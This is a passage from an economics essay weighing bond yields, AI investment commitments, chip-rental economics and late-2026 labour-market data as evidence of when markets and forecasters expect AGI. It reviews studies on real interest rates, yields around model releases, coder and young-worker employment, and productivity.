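Rates are no longer so low. The yield on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds rose from −0.6 percent at the end of 2021 (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*) to 3.19 percent by 23 November 2026, when the ten-year yield was 2.78 percent (Aktiencheck, 2026, *US-Anleihen*). At auction, ten-year inflation-linked bonds yielded 1.843 percent in November 2025 (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*) and 2.903 percent a year later, the highest auction yield since July 2002 according to *US-Inflationsanleihen*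 (2026).

These yields are still far too low for investors to be confident of explosive growth soon. If they were sure that growth would jump to 30 percent at the end of 2031, the ten-year real rate would be about 15.6 percent.

The yields are much harder to interpret for later dates. Suppose the 30-year rate would be 2 percent if nobody expected AGI. A yield of 3.19 percent would then imply a 32 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent after 20 years. If the rate without AGI would be 3 percent, the implied chance is only 6 percent. Nobody can observe that baseline rate. Alternatively, investors might be certain that AGI will arrive in 20 years but expect it to raise growth to only 4 percent. That would give a 30-year yield of 3.0 percent, close to the actual one. So a bond yield can't separate beliefs about AGI's date from beliefs about its effects.

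The rise in real yields also has several explanations that don't involve AGI. The Federal Reserve held down yields on inflation-linked bonds by buying many of them during the pandemic, and it has since stopped. The US government is running a deficit of about 6 percent of GDP. Another Aktiencheck article, *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributes a rise of a quarter of a percentage point in the ten-year real yield over four trading days in November to expectations of stricter Federal Reserve policy.

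AI seems to be pushing interest rates up, but mainly through investment. Cowen predicted in *AI could have a surprising effect on interest rates* (March 2024) that real rates would rise because an AI boom would need huge spending on chips and power. So far he has been right about the direction. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies issued almost $220 billion of bonds in the first seven and a half months of 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). Companies competing for savings can raise rates even if households don't expect to be richer.

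Economists also estimate a neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it down. Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026) reports a New York Fed estimate of 1.65 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.36 percent in early 2025. Analysts attribute the increase to AI investment and government debt. The increase is small, and because the estimate relies on past data, it would be slow to reflect a change in beliefs about AGI.

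### Who has to believe it, and who gets the gains?

Low interest rates might only mean that few people with money have thought about AGI. Chow and colleagues reply that households can be short-sighted as long as financial markets aren't. But a few far-sighted investors can't easily move a market with $31.8 trillion of US government debt. They could bet that bond prices will fall, but if other investors ignored AGI until 2038, the bet might lose money for a decade before paying off.

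A different objection concerns who gets richer. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" covers more than one thing. Interest rates depend on how much people will value an extra dollar later, and average growth can be a poor guide to that.

Suppose average consumption quadruples in ten years. If everyone shares equally in the growth, the formula's assumptions give a real interest rate of 16 percent. Now suppose the average grows just as fast, but consumption halves for nine people in ten and rises to about 35 times its current level for the tenth, and nobody knows in advance who will gain. The real rate would then be about −5 percent, because most people would badly want savings to fall back on.

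Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. These figures come from the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

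There are signs that the gains from AI are already unequal. *Get used to the K-shaped economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports an Oxford Economics estimate that AI has added more than 7 percent to American household wealth, mostly benefiting people who were already well off. *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world* (Dolan) cites Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard, who found that estimates of the neutral interest rate have closely followed workers' share of income. Perkins argues that either this share must recover or talk of permanently higher yields is probably wrong. If AGI cuts workers' share of income as much as most models in this field predict, Chow and colleagues' argument is much weaker.

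People may also keep wanting more money as the economy grows, if growth brings new things to buy or if they care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours. In either case, faster growth would not make an extra dollar worth less to them, so it would not push up the real interest rate.

### Saving for a share of AI income

Households that expect AGI could also save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes people competing to save because their wealth when AI arrives determines how much of the income from AI they will get.

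In this earlier model, AI replaces all human labour on arrival, and productivity growth rises from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, but AI now does it, and households receive shares of it according to their wealth. A household with *k* of capital, when the average is *K*, gets a share proportional to

$$\left(\frac{k}{K}\right)^{\lambda}$$

If λ is zero, wealth makes no difference. If λ is 1, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more AI labour, and if λ is 4, it gets 46 percent more. Maresca takes the probability of AI arriving each year from Cotra's forecasts or from Metaculus, and calculates real interest rates in the first year after people start to expect it:

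| Effect of wealth on AI income | One-year rate, Cotra's dates | 30-year rate, Cotra's dates | One-year rate, Metaculus dates | 30-year rate, Metaculus dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Proportional (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Strong (λ = 2) | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| Very strong (λ = 4) | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

More saving normally lowers interest rates, but here capital, unlike a bond, gives its owner a claim on future AI labour. At ordinary rates everyone would want to borrow to buy capital, so the interest rate has to rise well above the return on capital to stop them. The extra saving also adds to the capital stock, which lowers the return on capital. Because all households save equally hard, none gains an advantage over the others, and they would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

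Households in the model start by saving about 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. The model also fixes the supply of AI labour, which probably makes households compete harder to build wealth before AGI arrives than they would in reality. If people could buy more chips afterwards, their wealth at the moment of arrival would matter much less.

Even without a race, Maresca's 30-year rates are at least 5.7 percent, well above the 3.19 percent of November 2026. Evidently, investors either don't expect both these arrival dates and 30 percent growth, or they expect something else to hold rates down. Maresca's two models predict different directions for rates mainly because they distribute income differently. In the 2025 model, identical households share a booming economy equally. In the 2026 model, the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may gain little or even become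 poorer.

People can also prepare for AGI by changing their career plans. Suppose six years of training costs a student $40,000 a year in lost pay, then raises their pay by $40,000 a year. Ignoring interest, the student breaks even only if the extra pay lasts until year 12. If AGI ends it in year 10, the student loses $80,000 overall, and if AGI ends it in year 20, the student gains $320,000. If many students decided against long training and AGI then arrived late, the economy would be short of doctors and engineers.

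### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) measure how US government bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. This method avoids having to guess what interest rates would be without AI. If Chow and colleagues are right and good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth, yields should rise around these dates.

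Bond yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline was still there six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower inflation expectations can't be the whole explanation.

The study used Metaculus forecasts of when AGI would arrive to separate good news from bad. The median date moved earlier for 17 of the releases and later for 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases for which the date moved earlier. A fall as large as the one over 15 trading days on either side of these releases would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time, based on a comparison with randomly chosen dates in the same years and allowing for the number of different bonds tested. The evidence is weaker for 30-day windows, where one of the two main tests no longer shows a clear effect.

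The pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi removed any single release, and when they controlled for economic surprises and stock-market volatility. AI news probably moves the bond market, though 30 dates is a small sample, and the dates often fall within weeks of each other.

It is much less clear what investors learned from the releases. In a simple model where everyone shares the same future, each release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases. That would wipe out most of normal growth, which is hard to believe. Alternatively, each release could have reduced the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering, by 0.098 points. The reductions would total 2.9 points, so investors in 2022 must have put the annual chance at 2.9 percent or more. That amounts to at least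 a 59 percent chance of an extreme outcome over 30 years, which is also hard to believe.

Unequal gains are a better explanation for the fall in bond yields. Investors who expect AI to threaten their pay have a reason to buy safe bonds, and so do wealthy shareholders who save most of their gains. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. This would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the benefits more widely. The main study covers only companies whose leading models are closed, so AI progress as a whole may have a smaller effect than that study suggests.

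Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer another explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If AI raises growth, the government will collect more tax and its debt will be safer, so investors accept a lower yield. But the price of insurance against a US government default barely moved around the releases, which is evidence against this explanation.

Yields can fall around releases and still rise overall in 2026, because companies' borrowing at other times can push them up. But this study is a problem for economists who treat rising real rates as a sign that AGI is expected sooner, because the news that brought forecast dates forward lowered them.

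Share prices are no clearer, as neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around the releases. High prices for AI companies might reflect confidence in their profits. But Chen (2026) suggests in *Hedging the Singularity*, a paper written mostly by AI agents, that people who fear AI will take their income may buy AI shares as insurance, and pay more than the expected profits alone would justify.

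### Buying chips for a date

Companies have already invested very heavily based on their expectations. AI investment has totalled $2 trillion since 2023, and companies will spend an estimated $5 trillion more by 2030, according to Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Is Fueling The Economy*. Dolan cites a higher Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion over five years, or about $1.5 trillion a year. Until recently, the big technology companies paid for all of their investment with their own cash, but they are increasingly borrowing.

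Spending on AI affects the rest of the economy before AGI arrives, and even before AI raises productivity much. In October 2026 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said that demand was rising ahead of supply, as Fakti's *AI boom pushes up interest rates* reports. Central banks may therefore have to raise interest rates for everyone, including firms outside AI.

Some companies have also committed to years of future spending. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in such commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as *Fortune* reported. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic attributed a loss in the same quarter mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. Long contracts protect a company from rising chip rents, but it must still pay for the computing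 if demand comes later than expected.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on chips that last five years. They earn $15 million a year from ordinary AI work, after running costs, and $40 million a year once AI can replace many workers. The return depends heavily on when that demand arrives:

| Higher demand starts in | Income over five years | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | $175 million | 19.5% |
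| Year 3 | $150 million | 12.7% |
| Year 4 | $125 million | 6.5% |
| Year 5 | $100 million | 0% |
| Year 8 | $75 million | −8.9% |

A company that borrows at a real rate of 5 percent makes a profit if demand arrives by year 4. At 7 percent, demand must arrive by year 3. A boom that raises interest rates therefore leaves companies a smaller margin for error in predicting when demand will arrive.

By year 8 the original chips have worn out, so the company has to buy new ones to serve the customers it was waiting for. If chips keep improving by 30 percent a year, a competitor that waited can buy the same computing power for $16 million. The data centres and power connections would still be useful, which reduces the loss on the whole project.

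At today's chip rents, income would be far higher than the example's $15 million. But those rents reflect a shortage, and they could fall a long way if the chips now on order come into service before there are enough customers for them.

Long contracts shift that risk from the owner of the chips to the AI company renting them. If an AI company rents the same chips for $30 million a year on a five-year contract, the owner earns 15 percent a year whether demand arrives in year 2 or year 8. The AI company makes $25 million in the first case and loses $75 million in the second. If those are the only two possibilities, the company should sign only if it thinks demand is at least 75 percent likely to arrive in year 2.

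Companies that rent chips to Anthropic are safe only while Anthropic can pay. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and if revenue keeps growing quickly, Anthropic may be able to afford its $895 billion of commitments without AGI. If growth stalls for several years and Anthropic can't renegotiate, the losses could spread to the chip owners and their lenders.

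## Which path do the data to late 2026 fit?

Unlike bond yields and chip orders, which depend on what people expect AI to do, employment and output depend on what it has already done. By late 2026 that was not much outside a few occupations. The US unemployment rate in November was 4.0 percent, its lowest since January 2025. But employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

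A low unemployment rate can hide job losses if people stop looking for work, as the economists in Karger's survey expected most displaced workers to do. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the US labour force shrank by about 1.04 million in the year to November. Even if AI had taken all of those people's jobs, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate only to 4.6 percent.

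The participation rate has fallen from 62.6 percent at the start of 2025 to 61.8 percent. A straight line to the economists' forecast for 2030 would put it at about 62.2 percent by now if AI progress is slow, and 61.4 percent if it is rapid. The actual rate is halfway between the two. But baby boomers are retiring and the government has restricted immigration, and either could explain the fall.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

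Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country where 164 million people have jobs. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) notes that the count covers announced cuts, which companies may not have carried out, and leaves out hiring freezes and workers who left and weren't replaced. Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

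The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps a similar count, recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's usefulness did not fall and recover that quickly, so these swings probably reflect the timing of a few large announcements and the reasons companies chose to give.

Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that in an OECD survey, 11 percent of employers that use AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 percent of those that don't. The main confounder is that growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some job losses from AI.

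Goldman also estimates that AI reduces US job growth by about 25,000 a month by replacing workers and adds back about 9,000 by making others more productive, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). If the net loss of 16,000 a month continued for five years, it would amount to 0.6 percent of jobs. Acemoglu, whose growth forecast is the lowest in Cunningham's collection, expects AI to eliminate less than 2 to 4 percent of jobs over that time, so job losses could speed up a lot and still fit even his estimate.

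### Programmers and the wider job market

Programming is one of the occupations where today's AI is most useful, so it is a good place to look for early effects. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) studies the occupations that depend most on programming, which make up 3.7 percent of US employment. The number of these jobs grew almost 5 percent a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and has grown about 1 percent a year since.

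Part of that slowdown happened because the industries that employ many coders stopped growing so fast. Crane and Soto, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, therefore compared actual employment with a hypothetical path that grows each month by

$$z = \sum_i s_i\,g_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of coders who work in industry *i*, and $g_i$ is the growth of all other jobs in that industry. The formula gives how fast coding jobs would have grown if they had kept pace with other jobs in the same industries. Relative to this path, growth since ChatGPT has been about 3 percentage points a year slower than before, which adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs. Crane and Soto don't claim that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many people who would have become coders found other work.

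The method can't rule out other changes that affected coders in particular. In 2022 a change in US tax law raised the cost of developing software, because companies could no longer deduct the whole expense immediately. The tax change is unlikely to explain the whole slowdown, which is about as large in industries with few coders, where the change should have mattered less. The timing is also hard to explain, because a statistical test puts the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but the gap widened significantly only in mid-2024.

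Companies may also have stopped hiring because they *expected* AI to replace coders. A manager who thinks the firm will need fewer programmers in 2028 has a reason to avoid recruiting people now and paying to dismiss them later. In that case, slow hiring is partly a result of forecasts of early AGI, and using it as evidence for those forecasts would be circular.

The Budget Lab at Yale measures how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole job market is changing and compares this with the periods when computers and the internet spread. In the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the job market was broadly stable, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The mix was changing slightly faster than in some earlier periods, but *ИИ пока не изменил рынок труда США* (2026) notes that the acceleration began before AI was widely used. The Lab's analysis of 14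 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI and employment (EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026)).

This is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but smaller effects are hard to see in a measure of the whole economy. If coding jobs are 3.7 percent of employment and grow 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they otherwise would, that lowers their share of all jobs by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Other changes, such as the recovery from the pandemic, could easily hide that.

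### Young workers

The most worrying figures are for young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the more exposed occupations has therefore fallen 19 percent relative to the others, a gap that stood at 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

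The gap comes mainly from less hiring, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. It remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or allow for rising interest rates, but shrinks when they account for education, the main confounder. Part of the gap opened before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

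If AI were shutting graduates out of work, their unemployment should also have risen. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compares recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market, with the previous four summers. It also compares the change with changes among older graduates and young people without degrees. It finds no significant rise, even when graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one are counted as unemployed. The aftermath of the pandemic makes it hard to choose a normal year for comparison, and AI may also have affected the young people without degrees.

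Both studies could be right. If 10 of 100 young people who would have worked in exposed occupations join 100 in other occupations instead, the groups become 90 and 110. The exposed group is then 18 percent smaller than the other, but nobody is unemployed. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a sales manager may still be worse off, so low unemployment doesn't show that AI has done young people no harm.

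The evidence on pay is weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that AI exposure has affected employment more than base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo, compares occupations that use Claude heavily with those that don't. It finds slower pay growth in the heavy-use occupations but no effect on employment. The slowdown was largest among the lowest-paid workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of it may be a return to normal.

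### More code, but few more releases

AI can make workers more productive before it replaces them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180 percent more changes to their code. They worked on 50 percent more projects but released only 30 percent more software.

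The researchers explain this with a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between what AI produces and the human work that follows, such as reviewing code. In a simple version with two equally weighted steps, if the other step stays the same, writing 2.8 times as much code raises final output by 24 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either the extra apps weren't very good or people hadn't found them yet. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most. Developers may also adopt AI when they are about to start a big project, although the matching should remove some of this bias.

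These results fit the bottleneck forecasts, but they are weak evidence for a late AGI date. They show what happens while people still have to review and release the code, and AGI would be able to do both.

### Productivity and GDP

AI's effect on economy-wide productivity is still too small to measure reliably. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, AI is involved in 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. If it makes that work 35 percent more productive, total productivity is at most 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI, or about 0.1 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. Productivity growth often varies by much more than that from year to year, so we can't infer much about AI from one good or bad year.

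Official GDP figures may also be missing part of the AI boom. American companies now invest about $400 billion a year in computing equipment. Much of it is imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. But Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made abroad, and Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that the statistics leave out most of the value of that design work. The paper estimates that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points and says the gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

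Correcting the error would raise estimates of the AI boom's size, but it wouldn't be evidence that AGI is closer. The missing value comes from chip sales, and companies can spend heavily on chips before AI replaces many workers.

Measures of how much AI produces have a similar problem. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) quotes an estimate by Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that US AI production was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing roughly 2,600 percent a year, or 27-fold, after adjusting for quality. This doesn't show that what customers get from AI grew 27-fold, just as 180 percent more changes to code didn't mean 180 percent more useful software.

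### Why quiet data fit both early and late dates

Forecasters who expect AGI soon don't necessarily expect much disruption in 2026. The Anthropic Institute's modest and extreme scenarios start from the same figures and separate only after 2027. As a rough illustration, suppose the share of work done with AI starts at 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and grows at a constant rate in each scenario, reaching 4 percent in the modest one and 30 percent in the extreme one by mid-2030. By mid-2027 the shares are 1.8 and 3.0 percent, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in employment figures. A year later they are 2.4 and 6.5 percent.

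The earliest dates also depend on automating AI research, which employs very few people. Crane and Soto estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have fewer than 15,000 employees. If AI replaced all of them and none found another job, the US unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. METR's evidence from inside Anthropic is therefore much more relevant to these dates than the monthly jobs report.

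The signs of disruption in the labour market don't support an early date for AGI either. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, companies would probably still hire fewer junior programmers as they learned to use existing models. Employment in US call centres is already 39 percent below its trend, according to a Goldman analysis that Infobae describes, but automating call centres doesn't require AGI.

Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the *Harvard Gazette* that the labour market so far has "very little predictive power" for AI's effects in five, ten or fifteen years (*Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet*, 2026). A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose that someone gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2031, and that the 2026 data were 90 percent likely to show little disruption if it does and 95 percent likely if it doesn't. Seeing little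 disruption should then lower their estimate only to 29 percent.

### What would change first

A few indicators should differ between the fast and slow paths before GDP or total unemployment does.

| Indicator | Latest reading | What would suggest a faster path |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by task | 25 to 57 percent of the workers who do a task use AI for it | Rapid growth in tasks where few people use AI now |
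| Share of AI use that is automated | No direct measure, but 20 percent of workers say AI does a task they used to hand to someone else | AI finishes most of its work without a person |
| Cost per finished task | $3.69 for Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad set of tests in September, up from $3.14 for Fable 5 | The best models get cheaper per task as they improve |
| Cognitive employment | Young workers in exposed occupations are 19 percent behind | Experienced workers fall behind too |
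| Labour share | About 60 percent in the Anthropic Institute's no-AI path | A fall of several points within two or three years |

The first two readings come from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed Americans. Adoption can change within months but is easy to misread, because someone who asks AI to polish one email counts the same as someone who gives it a week's work. In the U.S. Census Bureau's August report, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of workers who had used AI in the previous week said it had cut one or two hours from their tasks, which is helpful but far from replacing them.

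The automated share is probably the most useful of the five, but nobody has a good measure of it for the whole economy. Companies can automate a task months before they reduce hiring, so this share should rise before employment falls. It also differs widely between the Anthropic Institute's modest and extreme scenarios.

A rising cost per task is harder to interpret. It could mean that AI workers will stay expensive for years, or that companies expect AGI soon and are competing for scarce chips. Economists would need to look at how much work companies buy as well as its price.

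The employment gap among experienced workers is the figure to watch. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) can show it sooner than most research because the lab plans to update its payroll data every month. A gap confined to people in their early twenties could mean that AI does only the simple work companies used to give beginners. If people in their forties also started to fall behind, AI would probably be doing work that takes years to learn.

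The labour share will probably change last, and errors in GDP make small changes hard to trust. If official figures missed profits worth 1 percent of GDP, a measured labour share of 60 percent would really be 59.4 percent. That difference is as large as the fall by 2030 in the modest scenario.
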